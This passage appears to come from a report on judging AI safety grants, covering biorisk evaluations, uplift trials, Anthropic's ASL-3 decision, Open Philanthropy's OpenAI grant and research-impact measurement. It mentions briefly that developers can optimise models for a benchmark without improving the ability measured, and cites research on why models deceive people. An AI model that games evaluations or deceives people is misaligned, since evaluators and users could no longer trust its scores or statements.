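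These changes also make it hard to compare counts from different years. Even if labs use the same amount of funded research, documented uses may rise in 2026 because labs have to disclose more, and fall later if labs keep more of their best models private. A funder that wants to follow the trend could ask the same few people at each lab the same questions every year.

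## Judging whether the use did good and acting on the finding

A funder may show that several labs run its benchmark and would have had nothing similar without the grant, yet still not know whether anyone is safer. A test does good only if its results are evidence about a real danger and somebody acts on them. Tests for biological risk are useful for checking both conditions, because labs run many of them and researchers have now compared the scores with what people can do in a laboratory.

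### High scores and real danger

Ho and Berg of Epoch AI (June 2025) reviewed eight companies' biological tests in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* Public benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. On most of these benchmarks, models scored below human experts in early 2023 but had since come close to the maximum score. Of the three that labs used most, LAB-Bench, WMDP and the VCT, only the VCT still left models much room to improve.

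A low score was useful because a model that can't answer the questions probably can't help an attacker much. Ho and Berg found high scores much harder to interpret. Written questions don't test manual skill or show whether an attacker could get a working laboratory. A benchmark can therefore provide good evidence that a model is safe, but lose most of its value once models score well on it.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested the link directly. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus. Half could use only the internet, while the others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the biological filters off. The researchers had chosen these models partly for their VCT scores. Four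 of the 77 people with AI finished the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

That result doesn't show that AI was useless, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI got further through most of the steps, and the researchers estimated from pooled results that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. But the result should have surprised anyone who had expected AI that scored far above experts on the VCT to turn novices into competent virologists.

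SecureBio, which built the VCT, and RAND later reanalysed the trial. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that much of the failure in the DNA assembly task happened before anyone needed manual skill. The original trial counted 56 people with AI as having requested the right materials, and 12 of them (21%) succeeded. Laboratory notebooks showed that only 29 of the 56 used the right pieces and method, which raises the success rate to as much as 41%. The models had often given wrong advice, and by 2026 newer models no longer made several of those mistakes. SecureBio has an interest in showing that AI is dangerous, but the notebooks are good evidence, and they suggest that a new trial might find a larger effect.

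*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) explains why a rising score may stop mattering. It treats an attack as a chain of stages and multiplies the chances of success at each. Suppose a novice has a 60% chance of planning an attack correctly and a 2% chance of completing everything else. A model that made the planning perfect would raise the overall chance from 1.2% to 2%, and further improvement on planning questions could not raise it any higher. Help with the laboratory work could raise it much more. The paper warns that AI design tools and automated laboratories are already making those later stages easier.

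They found no biological test that covered the whole chain, still had room for higher scores and had been accepted by several companies. A VCT score alone does not trigger their proposed threshold, because the best models already beat experts on that test.

Labs have slowly been moving to trials with people. In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) found that only one of seven developers, Anthropic, had reported such a trial. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes another, which compared how well novices could plan with Reflection's model and with a rival's. The trial was small, involved no laboratory work and produced no statistically significant result. Reflection used it as one input to its risk assessment. A funder whose benchmark is now close to its ceiling can reasonably say that the benchmark gave labs an early warning, but not that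 the latest score measures the danger.

### What the ASL-3 decision rested on

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards than it had used before, including stronger security against model theft and classifiers that block help with biological weapons. On the same day it released a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, under the older ASL-2 safeguards. Both models took the same tests, so we can see which results could explain the difference in safeguards. The table is based on the system card Anthropic published for both models.

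| Test | Who built or graded it | Anthropic's line | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial of people planning to acquire a weapon | Deloitte graded the plans | Acceptable up to 2.8 times the score without AI | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| Long virology task 1 | SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science | Safe below 0.5; dangerous above 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Long virology task 2 | The same three | The same | 0.72 | 0.635 |
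| VCT | SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Four parts of LAB-Bench | FutureHouse | Human level on all four | Reached on three | Close to human level |
| Questions about weapons | Deloitte | 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

VCT scores can't explain why Anthropic treated the models differently. Both scored above the threshold on the test, and so had Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had released months earlier under ASL-2. Anthropic also called the test saturated. The best public argument that the VCT influenced the decision is that Anthropic later used a chart of rising VCT scores to explain it, and these facts weaken that argument.

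The planning trial, the long virology tasks and interviews of the models by Deloitte's biosecurity staff did separate the two. Even here, Anthropic used judgment. Opus 4 was on the acceptable side of the line in the planning trial, but Anthropic thought 2.53 was too close to 2.8 to rule out the danger. Each group had only 8 to 10 people, so that caution seems right. (The trial's upper line, at five times the score without AI, makes less sense. As Ho and Berg noticed, people without AI averaged 25%, so a group with AI would have needed 125%.)

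The timing makes it harder to claim that the tests caused the decision. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after launching Sonnet 3.7 that it would apply the protections to its next most advanced model, whether or not it had shown they were necessary. One reason was that Sonnet 3.7 had already improved on tasks related to biological weapons. The tests of Opus 4 therefore confirmed an existing plan. Testing probably had more influence on the decision about Sonnet 4, which the plan didn't cover. If so, the clearest decision based on the results was to release that model without the stricter safeguards.

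Some of the evidence came from SecureBio, which foundations support. In the same report, Anthropic cited Opus 4's stronger performance on "virus acquisition tasks", almost certainly the ones built with SecureBio, as one sign that it was more dangerous than Sonnet 4. Anthropic also said that conversations with SecureBio, Deloitte and others had "underscored" that AI would mainly help attackers by assisting them through long projects. This is why the classifiers aim to stop extended help rather than block every dangerous fact. The word "underscored" suggests that the experts confirmed something Anthropic already believed.

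SecureBio therefore has a better claim to have influenced the decision through these tasks and its advice than through its famous benchmark. Coefficient Giving has a weaker claim because Anthropic itself may have paid SecureBio for the tasks, and a contract would show whether it did. Anthropic also ran FutureHouse's LAB-Bench, which an Open Philanthropy grant probably supported, but Opus 4 scored below that test's threshold.

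It is also unclear how much good the safeguards did at first. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* says that the company hadn't determined whether Opus 4 needed them and might remove them. Eight days before activating ASL-3, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues included Opus 4 without its filters, so the classifiers probably prevented little harm by novices in 2025. The larger benefit may have come later, because Anthropic had a year's practice with the safeguards before June 2026, when it judged that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". A funder who stopped tracing at the end of 2025 would have missed this later benefit.

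### When use does harm

A safety test can also help a lab improve the ability it measures. FutureHouse designed LAB-Bench to test whether models can be useful research assistants in biology, so a lab can advertise a high score even though it is also a safety warning. A lab that trains its models to score better may make them more useful to attackers as well as scientists. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that developers can also optimise a model for the benchmark without improving the underlying ability. A funder should therefore ask whether a lab's product teams also use the test. Safety fellowships can likewise contribute to capabilities when their alumni go on to work on them.

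A grant can also make a lab more credible. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. It expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership with OpenAI rather than from the research the money paid for (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director were to oversee the lab's safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, careful analysis of future policy problems and good basic research.

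OpenAI set up a profit-making arm in 2019 and took $1 billion from Microsoft. Several senior staff left and founded Anthropic in 2021, the year Karnofsky left OpenAI's board. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, which greatly intensified commercial competition. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, but he was back within days, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

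Critics had objected to the grant well before this. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that OpenAI was mainly getting public validation from a respected safety funder. By Hoffman's count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. It was 60 times what Open Philanthropy had recommended the year before for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit that worked on the theory of AI alignment. Open Philanthropy also disclosed a personal conflict of interest. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy and lived with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister.

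In the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, an anonymous commenter who claims to have reviewed messages from the time defends the grant. The commenter says that Altman invited Open Philanthropy to join but didn't need its money, and that Karnofsky encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance. The commenter adds that influence on a board is hard to prove.

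The defence is right that the grant didn't create OpenAI, which had existed for more than a year. But $30 million would be roughly a fifth of OpenAI's donations, since it later said that it had raised less than $45 million from Elon Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. Critics who blame the grant for ChatGPT still have to show what OpenAI would have done without it, just as a funder would have to if it wanted the credit. OpenAI would probably have found another $30 million, since it was able to attract $1 billion from Microsoft two years later.

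The better argument for calling the grant a mistake is that it was mainly supposed to bring influence, and nobody has published a specific decision that OpenAI made differently because of Karnofsky. OpenAI's early safety research isn't good evidence of that influence, since Amodei and Christiano were already working there. Open Philanthropy planned a thorough review after three years but doesn't appear to have published one. On the public record, the grant bought access at a high price and gave OpenAI some credibility. It may still have been a reasonable bet in 2017, when a seat on the board of a leading lab was a rare opportunity, but a funder shouldn't list it as a success.

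### What happens when funders reward visible use

Once grantees know that a funder counts uses, they have a reason to choose work that labs can adopt quickly. If the funder requires the research from every grant to be in use after two years, a theory of why models deceive people will nearly always look like a failure.

Suppose a funder thinks a benchmark and a theory project each have a 50% chance of being good. A good benchmark has a 60% chance of visible use within two years, and a bad one has a 10% chance. Finding no use should lower the funder's confidence in the benchmark from 50% to 31%. A good theory project has a 2% chance of visible use in that time, and a bad one has no chance, so finding no use should lower the funder's confidence only to 49.5%. A funder that cuts both grants because it found no use is treating the two findings as equally informative.

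Rewarding use also favours work that labs already want and would often have paid for or done themselves, so visible use could rise while each grant makes less difference. Rewarding use gives labs some power over which research gets funded and published, too. A grantee that needs a lab to adopt its work may hesitate to publish a result that embarrasses the lab, and a group that mainly criticises labs may have no adoption to report.

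Britain has tried rewarding visible use on a national scale. In the Research Excellence Framework (REF), expert panels grade university research, and the grades help determine how the government distributes about £2 billion a year. Universities also submit "impact" case studies showing how their research changed something outside academia, which counted for 20% of the result in 2014 and 25% in 2021.

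Technopolis, a consultancy, estimated that the 2014 round of the UK's Research Excellence Framework cost £246 million, including about £55 million for the impact part, and that the 2021 round cost £471 million. Universities submitted nearly 7,000 impact case studies in 2014, so each cost around £8,000, mostly in staff time. At that rate, or about $10,000 each, an AI safety funder would spend $2 million to trace 200 grants. That is just over 1% of the $157 million that Coefficient Giving gave to technical safety in 2025. Tracing a random sample of 20 grants would cost $200,000.

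Nicholas Stern's 2016 review for the government concluded that the REF's case studies had encouraged universities to engage with outsiders. But the format seems to favour simple stories. Trisha Greenhalgh and Nick Fahy studied 162 case studies in community health and found that most described a fairly direct path from research to impact, often ending with a change in clinical guidelines. A changed guideline shows that the research was used, but patients benefit only if the guideline is right and doctors follow it.

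Asking researchers to predict their impact caused a different problem. Jennifer Chubb and Richard Watermeyer interviewed about 50 academics in Britain and Australia about the impact statements that funders required in grant applications. Many described exaggerating or inventing impacts to win money. The interviews were about grant applications, not the REF, and they can't show how common the practice was. It is even harder to tell whether the REF has changed what people study, because nearly every British university takes part, leaving no obvious comparison group.

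Two of the REF's rules are worth copying. In 2021, universities could claim recent impact from research going back to 2000, so work that took years to have an effect could still count. They also needed only a few case studies for each group of researchers, so most researchers didn't have to show any impact of their own. An AI safety funder could similarly judge a portfolio of theoretical grants together, over ten years or more, and expect most of them to have no impact.

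### A form for an honest claim

An honest claim that research was used includes the user, the output and its version, the dates, the grade, the source of the evidence and the most likely rival explanation. It also needs a grant record that connects the money to the output. The table applies this form to Open Philanthropy's claim that governments and labs were already using some of its agent benchmarks.

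| User | Output and version | Known use | Grade | On whose word | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government | Cybench, with bugs fixed and more steps allowed | November 2024 to late 2025 | In routine use | Its own reports | It could have built its own test sooner |
| US government | LAB-Bench | November and December 2024 | In routine use at that time | Its own reports | Other biology tests existed |
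| UK government | Cybench | December 2024 | Mentioned | Joint report with the US | It relied on its own hacking tests |
| Anthropic | Cybench | 2025 | Tried | Its system card | It had already planned tests of dangerous abilities |
| Anthropic | Four parts of LAB-Bench | May 2025 | Tried | Its system card | It had several other biology tests |
| OpenAI | ProtocolQA, a part of LAB-Bench, with open-ended answers | April 2025 | Tried | Its system card | It could have written similar questions |

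OpenAI used part of LAB-Bench, which Open Philanthropy probably funded, so searching for LAB-Bench as well as Cybench fills the gap for OpenAI. Anterola and colleagues list the open-ended version as OpenAI's own variant, so OpenAI did some of the work. The lab entries all date from after Open Philanthropy's letter, so they still don't justify the word "already".

If its records confirm that it paid for LAB-Bench, Coefficient Giving could now replace the original sentence with this:

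"We recommended $5.9 million for two benchmarks, Cybench and LAB-Bench. The US government ran both in late 2024 and kept running a modified Cybench through 2025. Anthropic has reported results from both, and OpenAI has reported results from an adapted part of LAB-Bench. We know of no published British results from either. These users were already testing for similar dangers and might otherwise have found or built other tests. We have no evidence that a score on either benchmark changed a decision. We also found no published government use of three other benchmarks we funded."

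The new version is much longer and less impressive, but readers can check nearly all of it, and donors can see how much of the $25 million it covers.

### Deciding whether to renew

Past use matters to a renewal only if it helps predict what the next grant will do. Cybench succeeded by most of the measures in this report, but models can now complete every task in it, so its record is a poor reason to fund more work of the same kind. It is a better reason to ask whether the Stanford team should build a harder benchmark, and whether CAISI or UK AISI is already building one.

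Heavy use can be a reason to pay less. If several rich companies rely on a test, they can probably afford to maintain it, and SecureBio already licenses its tests to labs. The funder might then pay only for what labs won't, such as publishing results the labs would rather keep private. If the use is harmful, heavy use is a reason to stop funding the work.

A lack of use should count heavily against a grant when the grantee promised a practical tool and the labs had time to try it but chose something else. The funder should first find out why, because labs may have rejected a test for being badly designed or for making their models look dangerous.

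For slow theoretical work, the funder has to rely on other evidence, such as the opinions of strong researchers who don't depend on the grant. Open Philanthropy did this with MIRI. In 2016 it had serious doubts about MIRI's research and found its technical quality hard to judge, but *Machine Intelligence Research Institute general support 2017* (Open Philanthropy, 2017) records a larger grant of $3.75 million over three years. One reason was that an outside machine-learning researcher had reviewed one of MIRI's theoretical results very positively. The grant did not depend on any lab using the work. This approach can also fail. In 2020, MIRI said that the main research push it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. MIRI was judging the research itself, whereas a count of uses in 2019 would have been zero whether the research was succeeding or failing.

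When making a grant, the funder should write down a renewal test that the grant could fail. Open Philanthropy wrote a test for its OpenAI grant. The key questions were whether OpenAI appeared to be a significant positive force for reducing risk, "and/or" whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was helping it to become one. The "or" meant that OpenAI could have passed by doing good work unrelated to the grant. A stricter test would have required Karnofsky to name, by 2020, at least one important decision that OpenAI had made differently because he was on the board, and someone else at OpenAI to confirm it.
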